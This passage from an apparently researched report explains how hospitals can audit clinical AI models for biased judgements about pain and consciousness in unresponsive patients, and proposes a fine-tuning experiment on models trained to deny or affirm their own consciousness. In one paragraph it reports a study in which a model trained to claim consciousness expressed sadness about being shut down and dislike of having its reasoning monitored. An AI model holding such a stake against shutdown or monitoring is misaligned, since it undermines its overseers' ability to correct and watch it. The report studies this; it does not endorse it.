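| A patient with a broken hip rates the pain at 8 | A patient with the same fracture cannot speak but grimaces when moved | Pain relief in both, with less certainty about pain in B | The model treats a missing report as missing pain |
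| EEG shows a response to commands | EEG shows no response | A much higher probability of consciousness in A; in B, slightly lower than with no test | The model takes a negative test as proof |
| The patient reports pain | The patient reports pain and a monitor shows a low reading | A somewhat lower probability of pain in B | The model trusts the monitor too much |

The set should also include a patient correctly declared brain-dead, to catch a model that attributes awareness to every patient. Each question should ask for both a probability and a treatment, because the models in Young and Matthews' pilot often just copied the patient's own pain rating.

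Everything else in the two versions has to match word for word. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot in which a clinical AI appeared to treat some groups of patients differently when prescribing. The researchers then found that one version of the prescribing question also said that the cases were invented, so they could no longer attribute the differences to the patients.

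Asking for probabilities lets the auditors calculate how much weight the model gave to evidence. Suppose the case states that an EEG test detects 38% of conscious patients and is wrongly positive in 10% of unconscious ones. A negative result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.90, or 0.69, and should lower a 25% probability of consciousness to 19%. If the model lowers it to 2%, it has used a ratio of about 0.06, as if the test rarely missed a conscious patient.

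Matched pairs can miss a biased prior, however. A model that rises from 2% to 7% after a positive result and one that rises from 25% to 56% have both weighed the evidence correctly, so any fault lies in the starting estimate. Auditors also need to compare the model's estimate before any test with a rough outside reference, such as the 25% of unresponsive patients who followed commands in Bodien and colleagues' brain tests.

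The same problem affects treatment. If a model recommends too little pain relief for every patient, comparing its advice between patients will not reveal the fault. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that comparing its advice with clinical guidelines may not reveal it either, if the guidelines come from a health system that undertreats the same patients.

### Measuring the noise floor

A language model may answer the same question differently when asked again. The noise floor is how often this happens, and auditors measure it by repeating each case unchanged in a new conversation each time.

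Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 invented cases ten times each through a model that made a series of decisions about each patient. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time on average. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious about a controlled drug, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's developer nor its published size predicted its rate. A hospital therefore has to measure this baseline disagreement for its own model and for each decision separately.

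Their pilot shows how easily random variation can be mistaken for bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, but simply repeating the original description changed 5 of 24.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a model is fair whenever its answers change no more often than the noise floor. For a yes-or-no decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that:

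expected rate of changed answers = average noise floor of the two versions + (difference in probability)²

Suppose a model recommends pain relief 80% of the time when a patient reports pain and 70% of the time when the same patient only grimaces, with the same probabilities in every case. Two answers to the version with a pain report will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and two answers to the version with only a grimace will disagree 42% of the time, for an average of 37%. One answer from each version will disagree 38% of the time. The model recommends pain relief for ten fewer patients in every hundred when they only grimace, but the rate of changed answers is only one percentage point above that average.

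The direction of the changes is much more informative. In this example, 24% of pairs recommend pain relief only for the patient who reports pain, and 14% only for the patient who grimaces. With 300 different cases, that would be 72 pairs against 42. By McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs whose recommendations differ, a split this uneven would arise less than 1% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

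The test can still miss biases that cancel out. If a model recommends too little treatment for vegetative patients and too much for minimally conscious ones, the total may look balanced, so the auditors should also examine each group separately.

### How many answers and cases to collect

A hospital that wants a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in recommended pain relief needs about 290 answers to each version:

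n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Smaller falls need far more data. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the hospital would need about 1,090 answers to each version.

The formula assumes that every answer is independent. Asking about 29 patients ten times each also produces 290 answers, but if those patients are unusual, repeating the questions will not reveal it. Young and Matthews were limited in this way by having only six original cases. Even if the results for all six had gone in the same direction, the p-value could not have fallen below 0.031, which is too high to be significant after correcting for seven comparisons.

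Suppose the fall averages ten points, with a standard deviation of 20 points between cases. The hospital would then need at least 32 cases, however many times it repeated each one. If it collected ten answers to each version of a case, about 60 cases would be enough, or 1,200 answers for each feature it tests.

The answers can be cheap to collect. Young and Matthews paid commercial services less than $15 for about 37,000 answers, although the largest models cost more. Writing 60 realistic cases and getting clinicians to agree on the right advice would probably be the main expense.

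### Correcting for many comparisons

A hospital that tests ten features on five decisions makes 50 comparisons, and two or three of them could look significant even if the model had no bias. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false. The auditors list the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.001 (0.05 divided by the 50 comparisons), the second with 0.002, the third with 0.003, and so on. They find the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, and treat that comparison and every one with a smaller p-value as significant.

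With ten comparisons, the first three limits are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015. If the three smallest p-values are 0.003, 0.009 and 0.04 and all the others are above 0.05, only the first two findings remain significant. In Young and Matthews' audit, 25 of 1,386 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after this correction.

If a finding does not hold up, the model may still be biased, because the audit may have been too small to detect it. The hospital should decide in advance how small a difference would not matter, for instance five percentage points in how often the model recommends pain relief. It can report no important bias only if the whole plausible range for the difference lies within that margin. Young and Matthews used a 90% confidence interval as the range.

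### Testing the version in use

An audit's result applies only to the model, instructions and settings tested. When Young and Matthews switched on extended reasoning in a DeepSeek model, its pain ratings rose by almost 0.4 points, but it offered an opioid 9 to 13 percentage points less often.

Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, also affects how consistent its answers are. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer stopped giving inconsistent answers. A model they accessed through an online service still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time.

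Setting the temperature to zero only for the audit would be misleading. Suppose a change of wording lowers a model's probability of recommending pain relief from 51% to 49%. At the ordinary temperature, this affects hardly any patients. At zero, the model may always give the likelier answer, so the same change would take it from always recommending pain relief to never recommending it.

Auditors should also test the complete product, including any guidelines it looks up and any safety filter, because these can change the advice. Developers sometimes update an online model without changing its name. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend remeasuring the noise floor whenever this may have happened, and the hospital should also repeat the rest of the audit.

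### The missing experiment on trained denial

An audit might show that a model recommends too little pain relief for patients who cannot report pain, but not why. Testing DeTure's conjecture requires changing a model's statements about its own consciousness while keeping everything else as similar as possible. No published study appears to have run the test proposed below as of early December 2026.

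One approach is to compare the same model before and after post-training. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) suggests this for a related problem, how models assess people with neurodevelopmental disorders. It also suggests testing versions saved at successive stages of training. But models often fail to follow instructions before post-training, and *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) excluded such models for that reason. Researchers could instead measure the probability the model assigns to "yes" or "no" as the next word, but they would still not know which part of post-training had caused a difference.

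A better approach is to give copies of one finished model a small amount of further training. One copy learns to deny being conscious, one to affirm it, and one to say that the question is open. A fourth gets the same amount of training on a neutral subject, such as the weather. All four then answer the matched clinical cases, which never mention AI. The researchers should train several copies of each kind, because copies can differ by chance even after the same training.

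This is feasible, as *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) shows. Chua and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to claim consciousness. The model then expressed sadness about being shut down and a dislike of having its reasoning monitored, although neither appeared in the training text. It remained helpful on practical tasks. The effects were smaller in two other models, so the clinical experiment should include more than one model. Chua and colleagues also released 3,096 examples of affirming and denying answers, which Kim and colleagues used to find the internal pattern they altered in their own models.

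A pilot could simply instruct a model to act as if it were conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues report that this instruction changed GPT-4.1's stated preferences more than the training did. But a model following it may be playing a character, so the pilot could not replace the training experiment.

The researchers would also need questions that the copies should answer the same way, such as which antibiotic is right for pneumonia. Kim and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing questions about whether things have minds with questions about physical properties such as durability. The table shows how to interpret the main possible results, provided the training has changed what the copies say about themselves.

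| Result, compared with the neutral copies | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The denying copies give lower probabilities of pain or consciousness and recommend less pain relief; the antibiotic answers stay the same | Supports the conjecture |
| The denying copies do this and the affirming copies do the reverse | Supports it more strongly |
| All copies agree within a small margin set in advance | Counts against the conjecture for this model and these cases |
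| The denying and affirming copies change in the same direction | Suggests that training on the subject of consciousness matters, whatever the model learns to say |
| The denying copies also do worse on antibiotics | Suggests general damage from the training |
| Only the affirming copies change, and they see awareness even in brain death | Shows the opposite error, not the one DeTure describes |

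A further version of the test could vary the reason the copies give for denying that they are conscious. Some would learn to say it is because they are software, others because their reports of feelings are not evidence, and others because they have no body. If the reason affects the advice, copies that discount their own reports should give less weight to a patient's report of pain, and copies that cite the lack of a body should give less weight to an EEG response in a patient who lies still. Copies that cite being software should advise as the neutral copies do.

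In the nearest existing results, from Kim and colleagues, three models' ratings of humans in general did not rise significantly when the researchers reversed the effect of safety training. In an earlier study, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), the same models showed a slightly larger rise (p = .050). DeTure has also called for training experiments, but to test whether denial makes a model's other statements about itself less reliable. *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions* concerns patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness, but it does not examine how the model's view of itself affects its answers.

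Even if small open models gave the same advice regardless of what they had learned to say about themselves, large commercial models might not. The developers of the commercial models are best placed to run the full comparison, because only they have the versions from before post-training.

### Asking for advice

Until someone runs these tests, doctors can take some precautions. Suppose a doctor is treating a man in a vegetative state who has broken his hip, and wants to ask an AI whether the man needs pain relief.

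Before asking the AI, the doctor should write down a judgement, such as "30% likely to be in pain; I would block the nerves to the hip". In Xu and colleagues' experiment, doctors who saw written AI advice before forming their own view deferred to it more often, although their final accuracy was about the same. The note also lets the doctor check later whether the AI changed the decision. The doctor should leave this judgement out of the question to the AI, because Lopez and colleagues found that models tend to repeat a clinician's mistakes.

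After the AI answers, the doctor can ask what it assumed about the patient's awareness and what the strongest case against its advice is. If the stated assumption is that vegetative patients feel nothing, the doctor can check it. The support for this step comes more from reasoning than from direct evidence. The AI may leave out the assumption that mattered, and a fluent opposing case could lead the doctor to abandon a correct decision.

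The doctor can also ask the AI for its recommendation twice, telling it to assume first that 25% of such patients are conscious and then that 1% are. If it recommends a nerve block both times, the dispute about consciousness makes no difference to that treatment. If it recommends an opioid only at 25%, the choice depends on the prior, and the doctor has to justify the prior used. This method also appears to be untested. The AI might ignore the new assumption and repeat its first answer, so the doctor should use Bayes' rule to check any probabilities it gives.

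A family asking about recovery from a coma can use a similar method. They can ask the AI for the chance of recovery if treatment continues, and then how much of the evidence comes from patients whose treatment was stopped early. If the AI gives the same percentage for recovery with continued treatment as for recovery among all the patients studied, and doesn't explain why, it has probably not separated the two.

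### Warning the AI about bias

Adding a warning to the question is easier than any of this. *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?* (Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz, 2025) tested this directly with two epilepsy cases, one on diagnosis and one on treatment. Each case had two versions, one about a wealthy man and one about a poor woman with the same symptoms and test results. In the diagnosis case, the man was a banker from Texas, and the woman was an undocumented migrant from Mexico with dirty clothes. Six models answered every version ten times, with and without an instruction to consider the case "after all irrelevant facts are removed".

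Without the instruction, the models diagnosed the man correctly 45 percentage points more often than the woman. With it, the gap fell to 27 points. In the treatment case, the gap fell from 25 points to 8. Average accuracy also rose, from 36% to 55% for diagnosis and from 51% to 63% for treatment. These figures are averages, and individual models differed greatly, as the results for diagnosis show.

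| Model | Man, no warning | Woman, no warning | Man, with warning | Woman, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% | 0% | 80% | 30% |

The warning worked very well for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gap widened from 70 points to 100, but that reflects a fall from three correct answers in ten to none, which could be chance. Grok 4.1's gap almost disappeared, mainly because its accuracy for the man fell sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap without the warning because it was wrong every time, so a hospital that looked only at the gap would have rated it the fairest of the six.

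The two patients differed in sex as well as wealth, so the experiment cannot separate sex bias from wealth bias. It also used only two cases, and developers have since replaced the late-2025 models it tested. Still, it gives a hospital good reason to test a warning on its own model before relying on the warning.

The warning may help less with patients who cannot speak. Most doctors would agree that dirty clothes have no bearing on epilepsy, and a capable model can classify them as irrelevant, but people disagree about whether a grimace is relevant to pain. A model that treats grimaces as reflexes could follow the warning by ignoring them. A more specific instruction, such as "do not assume that a patient who cannot respond feels nothing", might work better, but the hospital would have to check that it did not cause the opposite error.

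### Checking and recording the advice

The doctor should compare the advice with a current guideline. Roy and colleagues provide some support for this, as their models usually chose opioid doses more accurately when the prompt included passages from guidelines. For coma after a cardiac arrest, guidelines advise waiting at least 72 hours before giving a firm prognosis, so this check can quickly expose a serious mistake such as an AI giving one after 24 hours.

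A guideline can also contain an outdated assumption, such as the 1994 task force's view of pain in vegetative patients, so the doctor should check the guideline's date and the evidence behind it.

The patient's record should show which model the doctor used, the exact question and answer, the doctor's first judgement, and what changed afterwards. Nobody appears to have shown that these records improve care, but without them, a hospital that later found a fault in its AI could not identify the patients whose treatment the fault had affected.

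### Keeping withdrawal decisions with people

An AI should never decide alone to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, because the patient's death makes a mistake permanent and hard to detect. A clinical trial offers a model for limiting the AI's role. Under the protocol of *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, an outside doctor who does not know which treatment the patient received assesses the chance of recovery after a cardiac arrest, but makes no recommendation about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment.

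A hospital could restrict an AI in the same way, by having it estimate only the chance of each outcome, with a range and the reasons for uncertainty. The doctors and family would decide which outcomes the patient would have accepted. Thoral and colleagues' system does nearly the opposite by showing how many colleagues would continue or withdraw treatment.

A doctor's signature is not enough of a safeguard if the doctor simply accepts the AI's advice. In *The PALLI-AI Framework*, Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026) draw a lesson from the Liverpool Care Pathway, a British plan meant to make dying patients more comfortable. Staff in some places followed it as a compulsory procedure, which contributed to harm. After an independent review, the health service replaced it with individual care plans. Mora-Delgado and colleagues would require a clinician's explicit authorisation before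 an AI starts or stops any end-of-life plan, as well as a record of the decision and a way to reverse it. The decision cannot be reversed once the patient has died, so the safeguards have to work before then.

### What American and European law requires

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from the medical device rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and advise health professionals, who must be able to review the basis of each recommendation for themselves. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption to say that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is medically appropriate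 and the software meets the other conditions.

An EEG program that looks for covert consciousness does not qualify for the exemption because it analyses a signal. A product designed to give families a prognosis does not qualify either. The device rules depend largely on what the maker intends a product to do, so a general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use may fall outside them, even though families use it to ask about a coma.

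The requirement that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation only partly protects against a biased prior. Software could list a patient's test results and cite genuine guidelines without disclosing how low a probability of consciousness it started from.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage known risks, examine their data for biases that could affect health, keep logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act specifically says that overseers should be aware of automation bias. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).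 The later date applies to AI in products that other European laws already regulate, such as medical devices, which must meet the existing device rules in the meantime.

### Reporting checklists for end-of-life AI

Researchers also have voluntary checklists for what to publish about medical AI. TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models, CONSORT-AI covers clinical trials, and DECIDE-AI covers early use with real patients. Mora-Delgado and colleagues argue that general checklists leave out problems specific to serious illness, and propose 22 additional items, called PALLI-AI.

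Several of these items apply directly to disorders of consciousness. Developers should explain how they will prevent a pessimistic forecast from causing the death it predicts. They should state whether the tool's errors are more likely to lead to more treatment or to comfort care, and who is responsible for its use. They should also report whether its percentages are accurate for the patients it will be used on, and give ranges instead of single figures. A tool that estimates a patient's wishes should support the relatives' judgement and any written instructions, not replace them.

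The checklist is still a proposal by three Spanish doctors, who developed it without patients, families or regulators. They graded only three of its 22 items as supported by controlled studies. They plan to revise it with an international panel that includes bereaved relatives.

They tried it on four published studies of AI in palliative care. Where these items applied, none of the studies adequately reported a safeguard against self-fulfilling forecasts, who was answerable for the tool, or how its makers would notice if it became less accurate. The developers may have had such safeguards without publishing them, so a hospital should ask for them before buying a tool.
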